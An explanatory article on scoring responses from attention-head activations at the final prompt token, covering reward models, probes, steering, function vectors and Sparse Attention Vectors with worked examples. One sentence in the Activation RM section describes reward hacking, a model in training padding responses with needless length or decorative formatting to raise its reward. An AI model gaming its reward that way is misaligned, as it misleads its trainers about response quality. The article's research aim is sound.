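# Attention-head activations at the final prompt token as features for reward modelling

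## What does it mean to score a response from attention-head activations?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to pick the best of several candidate responses, and as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure that adjusts a language model towards responses people prefer. They usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a large neural network on a large collection of human comparisons. Scoring from attention-head activations takes less data and compute, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. A developer puts the response into a prompt that asks for an evaluation, runs an existing language model over that prompt, and takes certain attention-head activations, which are vectors the model computes, at the last position. A few dozen or a few hundred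 labelled examples are enough to turn those vectors into a score.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). The model turns each token into a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors that enter it and adds the update to them, so each position holds a running sum called the residual stream, or the hidden state in many papers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token that could come next.

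Within a layer, a feed-forward network treats each position separately, while the attention mechanism carries information from one position to another. The attention mechanism consists of a number of attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and so obtains a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ at every position. At position $i$ the head compares its query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and averages the values:

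$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_m}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_m}\right)}$$

Here $d_m$ is the length of the head's vectors, which is the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1, and a large weight means that much of the output at position $i$ comes from token $j$. The vector $h_i$ is the head activation. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (Mitra, Huang et al., 2024) gives the same formula in matrix form and uses its value at the last token as the features for Sparse Attention Vectors (SAV), a classifier that needs only a few labelled examples.

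The sum runs only over positions up to $i$. A model trained to predict the next token needs this restriction, called the causal mask, because the token to be predicted would otherwise leak into the input. The vectors at each position therefore depend only on the text up to and including that position, so only the heads at the last token can use the whole text.

Once the heads have produced their activations, the layer joins them end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection. Cutting that matrix into one block $W_m$ for each of the $H$ heads gives an equivalent form, in which every head adds its own contribution to the residual stream $x$:

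$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{m=1}^{H} W_m\, h_i^m$$

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes attention this way and takes activations after the averaging step and before the multiplication by $W_m$. Later work on head activations uses the same point. At that point, each head still has its own short vector, which a researcher can examine or change without touching the others. The layer then projects and sums these vectors into one long vector, and a researcher cannot tell from the sum alone what each head contributed. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, each token has 1,024 head activations of 128 numbers each.

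### Reward models and LLM judges

The standard reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that a human labeller chose and a response $y_r$ that the labeller rejected. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the training objective from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

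$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected response scores two points higher, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability or the loss, so a single score means little without another to compare it with. Researchers therefore often measure a scorer by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, which is 50% for random guessing.

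To produce the score, developers take a language model and attach a reward head, which despite its name has nothing to do with attention heads. It is a single linear layer that maps the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer, to one number. The formula in *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for inspecting reward models, is

$$r = w^{\top}\, \mathrm{LN}(h_{\text{final}}) + b$$

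where LN is a normalisation step, $h_{\text{final}}$ is the hidden state at the last token, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. In ordinary practice developers fine-tune the whole language model along with $w$ and $b$, so training can reshape the hidden state until a linear layer is able to extract the score from it.

The standard design thus already relies on the last token. Head-based scoring differs by keeping the language model frozen and using the separate head activations of many layers, whereas the reward head uses only the accumulated sum at the end. Its prompt also comes from work on LLM judges.

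An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to evaluate responses in words, without further training. Lambert reproduces a widely used judge prompt that asks the model to act as an impartial judge between two assistants and lists qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. The prompt also warns against favouring the longer response or the one that comes first, and tells the model to give a short explanation followed by a letter for the winner. A developer can change the judge's criterion by rewriting a sentence, whereas a trained reward model needs new data and another round of training. However, according to Lambert, LLM judges tend to perform worse than trained reward models on the benchmarks that test this task.

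A developer can get a graded score by asking the model a yes-or-no question and taking the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next token. The model computes that probability from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which includes the output of every attention head at that token. Head-based scorers use the activations at the same position, but they derive a score from them using labelled examples instead of relying on the model's own answer.

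### The evaluation prompt and its last token

Evaluation prompts take two main forms, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) sets out both. The single-response form contains the original request, one response and a question about a criterion. A short example, with the final token in bold:

> Input: Name the capital of Australia. Response: The capital of Australia is Canberra. Does this response meet the criterion of factual accuracy**?**

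The paired form puts two responses side by side and asks for a choice:

> Input: Name the capital of Australia. Response A: The capital is Sydney. Response B: The capital is Canberra. Which response better meets the criterion of factual accuracy**?**

In both examples, the question mark is the final prompt token if nothing follows it. Many models expect a chat template, which adds markers to close the user's turn and open the model's. The last of those markers is then the final prompt token. The natural next token is "Yes" or "No" in the first example and "A" or "B" in the second.

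The two forms call for different labels. With a single response, the label records whether that response meets the criterion, and the developer can compare any number of candidates by their scores, running the model once per candidate. With a pair, the label marks whether the better response is in slot A or slot B. A scorer fitted to these labels learns to predict which slot holds the better response, and it gives no score for a response on its own. Ranking ten responses by comparing every pair therefore takes 45 runs, or 90 if the developer also tries each pair in the reverse order.

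The prompt's wording also determines how soon the verdict follows the final prompt token. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* includes one version of the judge prompt that ends by asking for "A" or "B", and another that asks for an explanation before the letter. With the second version, the letter will depend on an explanation that the model has not yet written at the final prompt token.

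The phrase "final prompt token" can also mean the last token of the user's question, before the response begins, but the method could not then distinguish between responses to the same question. Suppose the question occupies positions 1 to $t$, and two candidate responses start at position $t+1$. The tokens at positions 1 to $t$ are identical in both cases, so the first layer receives identical vectors there. The causal mask stops later tokens from entering the heads' averages at those positions, so the first layer's outputs there are identical too. Those outputs form the input to the second layer, and the same argument applies to each layer in turn. Every head activation at position $t$ is therefore the same for both candidates. Any scorer that uses only those activations must give the two responses equal scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula then returns a probability of exactly one half.

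Activations at position $t$ differ between questions, so a classifier could in principle use them to predict how hard a question is, or how likely the model is to answer it well. This might help a developer decide which questions to sample more, but the classifier could not rank two answers to the same question. Scoring a response requires the final prompt token to be the last token of an evaluation prompt that includes the response.

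Some methods take their activations at the end of the response, with no evaluation question after it. Li and colleagues join a question to an answer and record the head activations at the answer's last token. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that scores several responses in a single run. It places the responses one after another in the same sequence and takes the hidden state at the last token of each, on the grounds that the causal mask makes this token a natural summary of the response. Because of the mask, the vectors for the second response can depend on the first, but not the reverse. These positions satisfy the basic requirement that the response come first. An evaluation prompt adds a statement of the criterion after the response, so the heads at the final token can draw on both. The same frozen model can then produce different activations for one response depending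 on whether the criterion is accuracy or politeness.

### Reading activations and steering with them

Researchers have put head activations to two uses. In the first, which amounts to reading, they treat the activations as measurements: the model runs as usual, and a separate classifier takes the recorded vectors as its input and returns a label or a score. The classifier may be a probe, a small model trained on the activations of a frozen one. Li and colleagues fitted one probe to each head, of the form

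$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

where $h$ is the head activation and $\theta$ is a learned vector of the same length, and trained it to tell true answers from false ones. SAV does without gradient training and compares each new activation with the average activation of every class. In either case the scorer ignores the model's own verdict, and the model need not generate any text at all.

The second use is steering, in which researchers change the activations while the model runs and let the change affect its output. Li and colleagues did this too, in the same paper and with heads that their probes had picked out. At each selected head they replaced $h$ with

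$$h + \alpha s\, \theta$$

where $\theta$ is now a direction of unit length associated with true answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They repeated the edit at every token the model generated, with the aim of making its answers more truthful. The Activation Reward Model (Activation RM) applies steering to evaluation. It overwrites the activations of selected heads with averages taken from labelled examples, asks whether the response meets the criterion, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) published the method in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

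Adding a vector to a head's activation keeps the information it already carried about the response, whereas overwriting the activation with a fixed average removes that information. The head then carries the same vector for every response, so any difference in the final score must come through the rest of the network.

A successful probe and a successful steering experiment also support different conclusions. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information correlated with the labels, but the model may not use that information to reach its verdict. A steering experiment shows that certain heads influence the verdict, but not that their natural activations track response quality, since the improvement may come from the injected average, which could act as a compact reminder of the task. Claims that "attention heads encode quality" therefore need support from both kinds of experiment.

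### Advantages and costs

The main advantage of this method is that it needs few labels. SAV uses about 20 examples per class, and the main experiments in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* use at most 130 for each group of tasks, so one person can label a new dataset in an afternoon. The scorer is also much smaller than a fully fine-tuned copy of a typical model, which has several billion weights. A two-class SAV scorer with 20 heads of 128 numbers each consists of 5,120 stored numbers and a list of heads. One frozen model can serve many criteria, with a separate small file for each.

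This makes it quick to add or correct a criterion. The preprint on Activation RMs emphasizes reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to raise its reward without improving its responses, for example through needless length or decorative formatting. Correcting a conventional reward model means collecting more comparisons and retraining it, whereas a few-shot scorer needs only some examples that label the padded response low and the plain, correct one high. The preprint also cautions that a few examples can specify a narrow criterion better than a broad one, and names mathematics as a domain that a handful of examples may not cover.

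The method requires access to the model's internals. Commercial interfaces return text and sometimes token probabilities, but they do not let developers read or change head activations. The method can therefore be used on models with public weights, or by companies on their own models, but not by outside users of closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude.

Freezing the model also carries a risk, because the scorer can use only what the model already computes at the point where the scorer reads it, and that may not be well suited to scoring. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, attached a reward head to a small language model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They expected its hidden states at that stage to be "likely sub-optimal for computing rewards", so they trained the model further, together with the head, on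 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Such training can make information about quality available where the scorer reads.

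## Why might attention heads at the last token carry information about quality?

A scorer built on a frozen model works only if the heads at the final prompt token already carry information about quality. There are four reasons to expect this. First, the information that determines the model's verdict has to reach that token, and only attention can move it there. Second, individual heads tend to specialise, so a few may suit a given criterion. Third, some heads separate true statements from false ones. Fourth, hidden states seem to track how likely the model is to solve a problem. The experiments behind these reasons are of different kinds, and some support less than they appear to.

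### Decodability, causal influence and causal use

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused claims about an activation. Decodability means that a classifier can predict the quality label from the activation. Causal influence means that changing the activation changes the model's verdict. Causal use means that the model relied on the quality information in the activation to reach its verdict when running without intervention.

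An activation can have decodability, causal influence or causal use without having the others. The length of the response may be decodable from a head even if it has no effect on later layers, so it has no causal influence. An experimenter may also change the verdict by pushing a head to values it never takes in an ordinary run, which is causal influence without causal use. In the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram examined, the depth at which an edit first changed the verdict was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe improved on the verdict. They claim that their results show decodability and causal influence, but they leave causal use open.

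A scorer that reads activations only requires that information about quality can be decoded from them. If its scores agree with human labels on new responses, the developer doesn't need to know whether the model would have relied on that information. A scorer that steers the model, such as the Activation RM, requires that the activations causally influence the model's output.

### How the response reaches the last token

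If two evaluation prompts differ only in the response, they end with the same token, so in most current models the residual stream at the last position starts out identical. (Some older models add a position code to each token's vector, so a longer response would change the starting point.) Feed-forward networks treat each position separately, so they can transform a difference but can't create one. The first difference at the last token must therefore come from an attention head. Since the model computes its verdict from the residual stream at that token, two responses that receive different verdict probabilities must produce different activations in at least one head there.

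This argument follows from the architecture and needs no experiment, but it doesn't establish what form the information takes at the last token. In the example about the capital of Australia, a head might carry little more than the word "Sydney", and a feed-forward network at the last token would then have to identify Sydney as the wrong city. A probe on that head would find the name of a city, and a few dozen examples would not be enough for it to learn which cities are capitals. Alternatively, the model might detect the mistake while processing the response itself, and a head might then copy the result to the last token. A probe on that head would find something much closer to a judgement.

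The argument also applies only to information that affects the verdict. If a flaw has no effect on the verdict, information about it need not reach the last token. The argument is weaker for prompts that ask for an explanation before the verdict.

### Heads that carry a task

Evidence that heads specialise comes largely from research on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable model continues with "small". In 2023 two groups reported that a model's activations hold a compact representation of such a task. Hendel and colleagues called it a task vector. Todd, Li and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, called theirs a function vector and traced it to particular attention heads.

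Todd and colleagues first tested the whole residual stream. They ran GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on many prompts containing examples of antonyms, and averaged the layer-12 residual stream at the last token across prompts. They then gave the model a new word with no examples and added the average at the same layer, and the model produced the antonym 24.3% of the time.

To find out which heads were responsible, they averaged each head's output at the last token over all prompts for a task $t$, giving $\bar h^m_t$ for head $m$. They also made spoiled prompts $\tilde p$ by shuffling the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task. While the model ran on a spoiled prompt, they replaced the output of one head with its average and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

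$$\mathrm{effect}(m) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; h^m := \bar h^m_t\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and kept the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads, a set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector is the sum of what these heads contribute to the residual stream on average:

$$v_t = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{A}} W_m\, \bar h^m_t$$

Adding the function vector $v_t$ at the last token, about a third of the way through the network, raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised it to only 9.5%. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.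 The vector also worked in ordinary sentences, such as those beginning 'The word "x", means', which GPT-J completed with an antonym 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it. The vector lost most of its effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers further computation rather than writing the answer directly.

The token's position matters too. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from several places in a prompt, choosing the heads and layer separately for each one. The vectors tended to work only at the colons just before an answer. This fits the idea that a model assembles what it needs when it has to answer, although the technique failed on Gemma 3 models.

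These experiments test causal influence, and they trace information about the task. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is particular to any one of them, so $v_t$ represents "give the antonym" rather than any particular antonym. The equivalent in an evaluation prompt would be something like "judge factual accuracy", which is the same for every response. A head that carried only this task information could help a steering method direct the model to the right question, but it would not help a classifier distinguish good responses from bad ones.

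In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether models depend on such heads in ordinary use. They compared these heads with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Many researchers had thought induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt took 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, ranked the heads on 26 tasks, and measured accuracy on 19 others. They disabled 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average across the task data.

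Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Heads that score high as one kind also tend to score fairly high as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt also disabled induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with over a billion weights, this reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. They also followed the heads through training and found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, but none change in the other direction.

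This experiment gives stronger evidence than Todd and colleagues' that the model uses what the heads carry, because it disables heads in a working model instead of adding a vector from outside. But disabling a head removes its entire output, so the loss of accuracy can't show which part of that output accuracy depended on.

Other studies also find specialised heads but don't agree on exactly which ones. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identified middle-layer heads involved in abstract reasoning and concluded that their outputs can count as function vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their average output on a task differs from what ordinary text would predict. On one task, only two of its top ten heads were among the ten selected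 by Todd and colleagues' procedure. Yet each set could produce a function vector that scored 0.40 when built with the better of two methods. Different groups of heads can evidently do much the same job, so a scorer may not need to find one particular set.

### Heads that separate true answers from false ones

The head probes of Li and colleagues are more directly relevant to reading quality from activations, because they distinguish between answers rather than between tasks. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. They paired the questions with their answers to get 5,918 examples, fitted their probes to the heads of LLaMA-7B on four fifths of them, and tested the probes on the rest.

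Many heads scored about the same as random guessing. The best one, in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly, and the other strong heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. A single probe on all heads reached 84.4%, only about one point more. Picking the best of 1,024 heads inflates its accuracy somewhat, because the top score is partly luck. But with nearly 1,200 test pairs, the standard error is about one percentage point, so luck can't explain a score so far above chance.

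This is good evidence of decodability, but it is less certain what the probe decodes. Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions. The benchmark also counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising evasive answers. Li and colleagues report that the probes are about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, which they take as a sign that the model has information it fails to express. However, the two accuracies are not directly comparable, because recognising a true answer can be easier than producing one.

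Li and colleagues' steering experiment is evidence that some attention heads causally influence a model's answers. Its main measure combines how often the answers are true with how often they are informative. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering and 31.2% when the researchers shifted the selected heads' activations in a random direction. Shifting them in the direction the probes had learned gave 34.8%, and shifting them from the average false activation towards the average true one gave 42.3%. The probes' direction was therefore not the best one for changing the model's behaviour. The experiment also measured answers that the model wrote itself, whereas an LLM judge evaluates answers written by others.

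Li and colleagues also applied the directions from TruthfulQA to three other benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. This tested the steering, not whether the probes would still classify answers correctly on those benchmarks. They may not, given that Mukherjee and Sitaram later described their own probes on LLM judges as "distribution-specific".

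Sparse Attention Vectors rely on the same unevenness among heads. Mitra and colleagues keep fewer than 5% of a model's heads and use them to classify images and text, which again shows only that the information can be decoded from those heads.

### Expected success in the hidden state

Another line of research starts from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the reward that an agent can expect from that point on. For a model working on a maths problem, with a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a partly written solution $s_t$ is the probability that the model will finish it correctly:

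$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r \mid s_t \,\right]$$

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict this value from the hidden state at one layer. The training penalised differences between successive predictions, and between the last prediction and the actual result. They then removed the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight, and its predictions hardly got worse even when fewer than 1% of the inputs remained. They call the remaining inputs value neurons. Each is a single coordinate of the hidden state, not an attention head.

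To check whether these coordinates matter, they set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows the average of four such experiments, one for each of layers 2 to 5.

| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Top 1% for the value probe | 20.3% |
| A random 1% | 74.6% |
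| Top 1% for a probe of the next token | 76.4% |
| 1% with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| 1% chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

The large contrast with random coordinates doesn't prove that the model uses an estimate of its own success. Some coordinates of the hidden state have very large values, and setting them to zero might disrupt the model whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues mention this possibility and call the ablations "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". In a further test on layer 2, accuracy fell by 38 points on MATH500 but changed by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall, which is evidence against general damage. But a maths solution takes many more steps than recalling a fact, so a small disturbance has more chances to cause a mistake.

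The main measurements also come from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so they can't rank one response above another. They were only moderately good at predicting whether the model would succeed. Xu and colleagues scored these predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The value neurons averaged 0.67, and question length alone averaged 0.62.

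Two further results are closer to scoring a response. The same measure mostly stayed above 0.8 at the end of the model's own solution. A related probe predicts how much each paragraph of a solution raises or lowers the chance of success. Xu and colleagues used it to choose among four candidate continuations at every step. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct.

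The hidden state therefore contains decodable information about success, at least for a model's own work on problems with definite answers. The ablations suggest a causal influence on solving problems, but not on judging someone else's response. They also don't show that attention heads carry the information, because each hidden-state coordinate sums contributions from the heads and feed-forward networks of every earlier layer.

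### Feed-forward networks and other tokens

The strongest evidence against concentrating on heads comes from Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five models pairs of prompts that deserved opposite ratings and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in the model's rating. They did this separately for prompts that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and prompts that asked for a category such as "Yes" or "No". Components that mattered in both formats presumably do the evaluating, and the ones that mattered in only one presumably turn the result into the required kind of answer.

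The shared part consisted mostly of feed-forward networks. It contained eight networks and no attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, nine networks and one head in Qwen2.5-7B, and four networks and three heads in Gemma-3-12B. In the larger Qwen and Gemma models it contained no heads. Late attention heads more often served a single format. On a test of grammatical acceptability in Gemma-3-12B, 14 of the 17 heads examined served only one format. A probe on one of these heads might fail when a developer changes the prompt from a rating to a yes-or-no question. The counts of shared components come from judgements of grammar, logical entailment and sentence similarity, which are narrower than most evaluations of a chatbot's response.

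Feldhus and colleagues also copied the activations of the shared part from a run with a high rating into a run that would otherwise have ended in "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the verdict to the positive answer in every pair from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. The verdict changed in only 22% of pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and 8% in Gemma-3-12B, with at most 26 pairs for each of these two models. The shared part therefore causally influences the verdict in some models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the components that produce the answer, but they acknowledge that the copied pattern might itself depend on the format. Mukherjee and Sitaram, who traced biased verdicts, likewise found larger effects through feed-forward networks than through attention.

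These findings concern what drives the verdict, so they don't rule out decoding quality from heads. If a feed-forward network evaluates the response at an earlier token, a head still has to bring the result to the last one. If it does so at the last token, heads in later layers can attend to that token and pick up the result. But each head passes on only a small part of what it attends to. In the 4,096-wide model described earlier, a head's output has 128 numbers, and information spread across the whole hidden state may not fit into any single head's output.

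Some information may never reach the last token. If a long response contains one wrong step in the middle, the vectors at that step may encode the error, but each head at the last token returns a weighted average over the entire prompt. Unless some head gives that step a large weight, the error will barely affect the activations that the scorer uses.

### Quality or the coming verdict?

The model also prepares its answer at the last token, so a head there may carry only the verdict the model is about to give, including any mistakes. Suppose the model's verdicts agree with human labels 70% of the time. A probe on that head would then reach about 70% accuracy, which looks like evidence that the head represents quality, but the developer could get the same result by reading the verdict directly.

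To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare the probe with the verdict on the same new examples, especially those where the verdict is wrong. A higher score for the probe can still be misleading. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for good responses and 0.85 for bad ones. Its verdict is always "Yes", so with equal numbers of good and bad responses it is right half the time. A probe that uses only this probability, with a cut-off of 0.9, would classify every response correctly, but a developer could get the same result by moving the threshold on the model's own output. A fair comparison therefore sets the threshold for the verdict probability using the same labelled examples that trained the probe.

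Comparing a probe with the verdict takes more test data than fitting a few-shot scorer. With 40 test examples, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a probe whose true accuracy is 80% could easily look no better than the verdict.

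## How are head activations extracted and turned into a scorer?

Sparse Attention Vectors (SAV) turns labelled examples into a scorer using only averages, comparisons of direction and a vote. Mitra and colleagues built it for models that take both images and text, and tested it on classification tasks such as telling safe requests from unsafe ones. They did not design it as a reward model, but a developer can make it score responses by using "good" and "bad" as the classes. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* includes SAV as a baseline on reward benchmarks.

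### Sparse Attention Vectors step by step

The developer collects about 20 labelled examples per class and puts each one into the same evaluation prompt. The frozen model processes each prompt once, and the developer stores every head's activation at the final prompt token. Qwen2-VL-7B is one of the two models Mitra and colleagues used in their experiments. It has 28 layers of 28 heads, with 128 numbers per head (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection*). One prompt therefore yields 784 vectors, or 100,352 numbers. At two bytes per number, 40 prompts take up about 8 megabytes.

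Let $x_i$ be a complete evaluation prompt with label $y_i$, and let $h^m(x_i)$ be the activation of head $m$ at its last token. For each head and each class $c$, the developer averages the activations of the $n_c$ examples in that class. The average is the class centroid:

$$\mu^m_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} h^m(x_i)$$

Each head now works as a small classifier. It assigns a prompt to the class whose centroid points in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity:

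$$s^m(x, c) = \frac{h^m(x) \cdot \mu^m_c}{\lVert h^m(x) \rVert \, \lVert \mu^m_c \rVert}, \qquad \hat y^m(x) = \arg\max_c \, s^m(x, c)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths.

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, and the developer has labelled two good responses and two bad ones. The activations are (5, 0) and (3, 4) for the good responses, and (−1, 3) and (1, 3) for the bad ones. The good centroid is (4, 2) and the bad centroid is (0, 3). The activation (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of $(3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 2)/(5\sqrt{20}) = 0.89$ to the good centroid and $(4 \cdot 3)/(5 \cdot 3) = 0.80$ to the bad one.

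| Activation | Label | Similarity to good centroid | Similarity to bad centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | good | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| (3, 4) | good | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| (−1, 3) | bad | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| (1, 3) | bad | 0.71 | 0.95 |

All four activations are closer to the centroid of their own class, so this head classifies every labelled example correctly. If a new response gives the activation (1, 1), its similarity is 0.95 to the good centroid and 0.71 to the bad one, so the head assigns it to the good class.

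SAV repeats this for all 784 heads, ranks them by the number of labelled examples they classify correctly, and keeps the top 20, which is about 2.6% of the total. To classify a new prompt, it takes a majority vote over this set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{m \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y^m(x) = c\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With two classes, 20 votes can split evenly, so a developer needs a rule for ties or an odd number of heads.

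MHaluBench is the closest to reward modelling of the tasks Mitra and colleagues used. Its prompts show a model an image and a claim about it, and ask whether the claim is a hallucination. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered 34.7% of these prompts correctly on its own and 80.8% with SAV. Fine-tuning on the same examples with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network, reached 78.3%. The model's own accuracy was below chance, so part of the gain may come from correcting a bias towards one answer. SAV also raised accuracy on two text-only tasks, from 88.4% to 94.5% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and from 62.7% to 78.8% on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

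### How many heads and labels SAV needs

Mitra and colleagues found that 20 heads gave nearly all of the accuracy that SAV could reach with more. *CALM* (Mehta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of audio classification, supports this. On VGGSound, a set of recordings of 309 kinds of sound, SAV's accuracy was 85.2% with 20 heads, 85.4% with 100 and 85.7% with 300. Adding labelled examples helps more reliably than adding heads. In both studies, accuracy rose with the number of examples per class, and for *CALM*'s own method the largest gains came between 5 and 10.

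Mitra and colleagues also replaced the centroids with other classifiers and added wrong labels. The table gives their results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. NaturalBench contains questions about pairs of similar images, in groups of four. A group counts as correct only if all four answers are right. The task in EuroSAT is to identify the type of land in a satellite image.

| Classifier on the selected heads | MHaluBench | NaturalBench | EuroSAT |
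|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 80.8% | 35.1% | 86.7% |
| Small trained network | 82.5% | 32.9% | 83.1% |
| Nearest labelled examples | 53.0% | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| Nearest centroid, 5 of 20 labels per class wrong | 81.9% | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Nearest centroid, 10 of 20 labels per class wrong | 50.3% | 3.3% | 79.0% |

The trained network did slightly better than centroids on one task and worse on the other two. When Mitra and colleagues redrew the labelled examples five times, SAV's results had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.7 points, so the difference on MHaluBench could be due to which examples were drawn. Comparing a new prompt with individual examples worked much worse, presumably because single activations contain a lot of variation unrelated to the class, most of which averaging removes.

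Averaging also explains the tolerance for wrong labels. In a task with two classes, if a fraction $f$ of each class's examples really belong to the other class, the expected difference between the centroids is

$$(1 - 2f)\left(\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}}\right)$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the difference is half as large but points in the same direction, so most classifications stay the same. If half are wrong, the difference disappears and accuracy should fall to about 50%, as it did on MHaluBench. The effect of wrong labels matters for reward modelling because people often disagree about which response is better.

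Transfer between tasks was weaker. Mitra and colleagues applied SAV heads chosen on VLGuard, which tests whether an image and instruction are harmful, to MHaluBench and got 55.3% accuracy. They count this as generalisation because the model alone scored 34.7% and a LoRA model trained on VLGuard scored 34.1%. But 55.3% is only about five points better than a coin toss and 25 points below SAV with heads chosen for MHaluBench. A developer with a working harmlessness scorer will therefore probably need new labels to score factual accuracy.

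### Different head weights for each class

SAV gives each selected head one vote, although a head may be good at recognising one class and poor at another. CALM (Class-Conditional Sparse Attention Vectors), the method of Mehta and colleagues, keeps the centroids but gives every head a separate weight for each class. It first turns a head's similarities into probabilities:

$$p^m_c(x) = \frac{\exp\left(s^m(x, c)/\tau_p\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(s^m(x, c')/\tau_p\right)}$$

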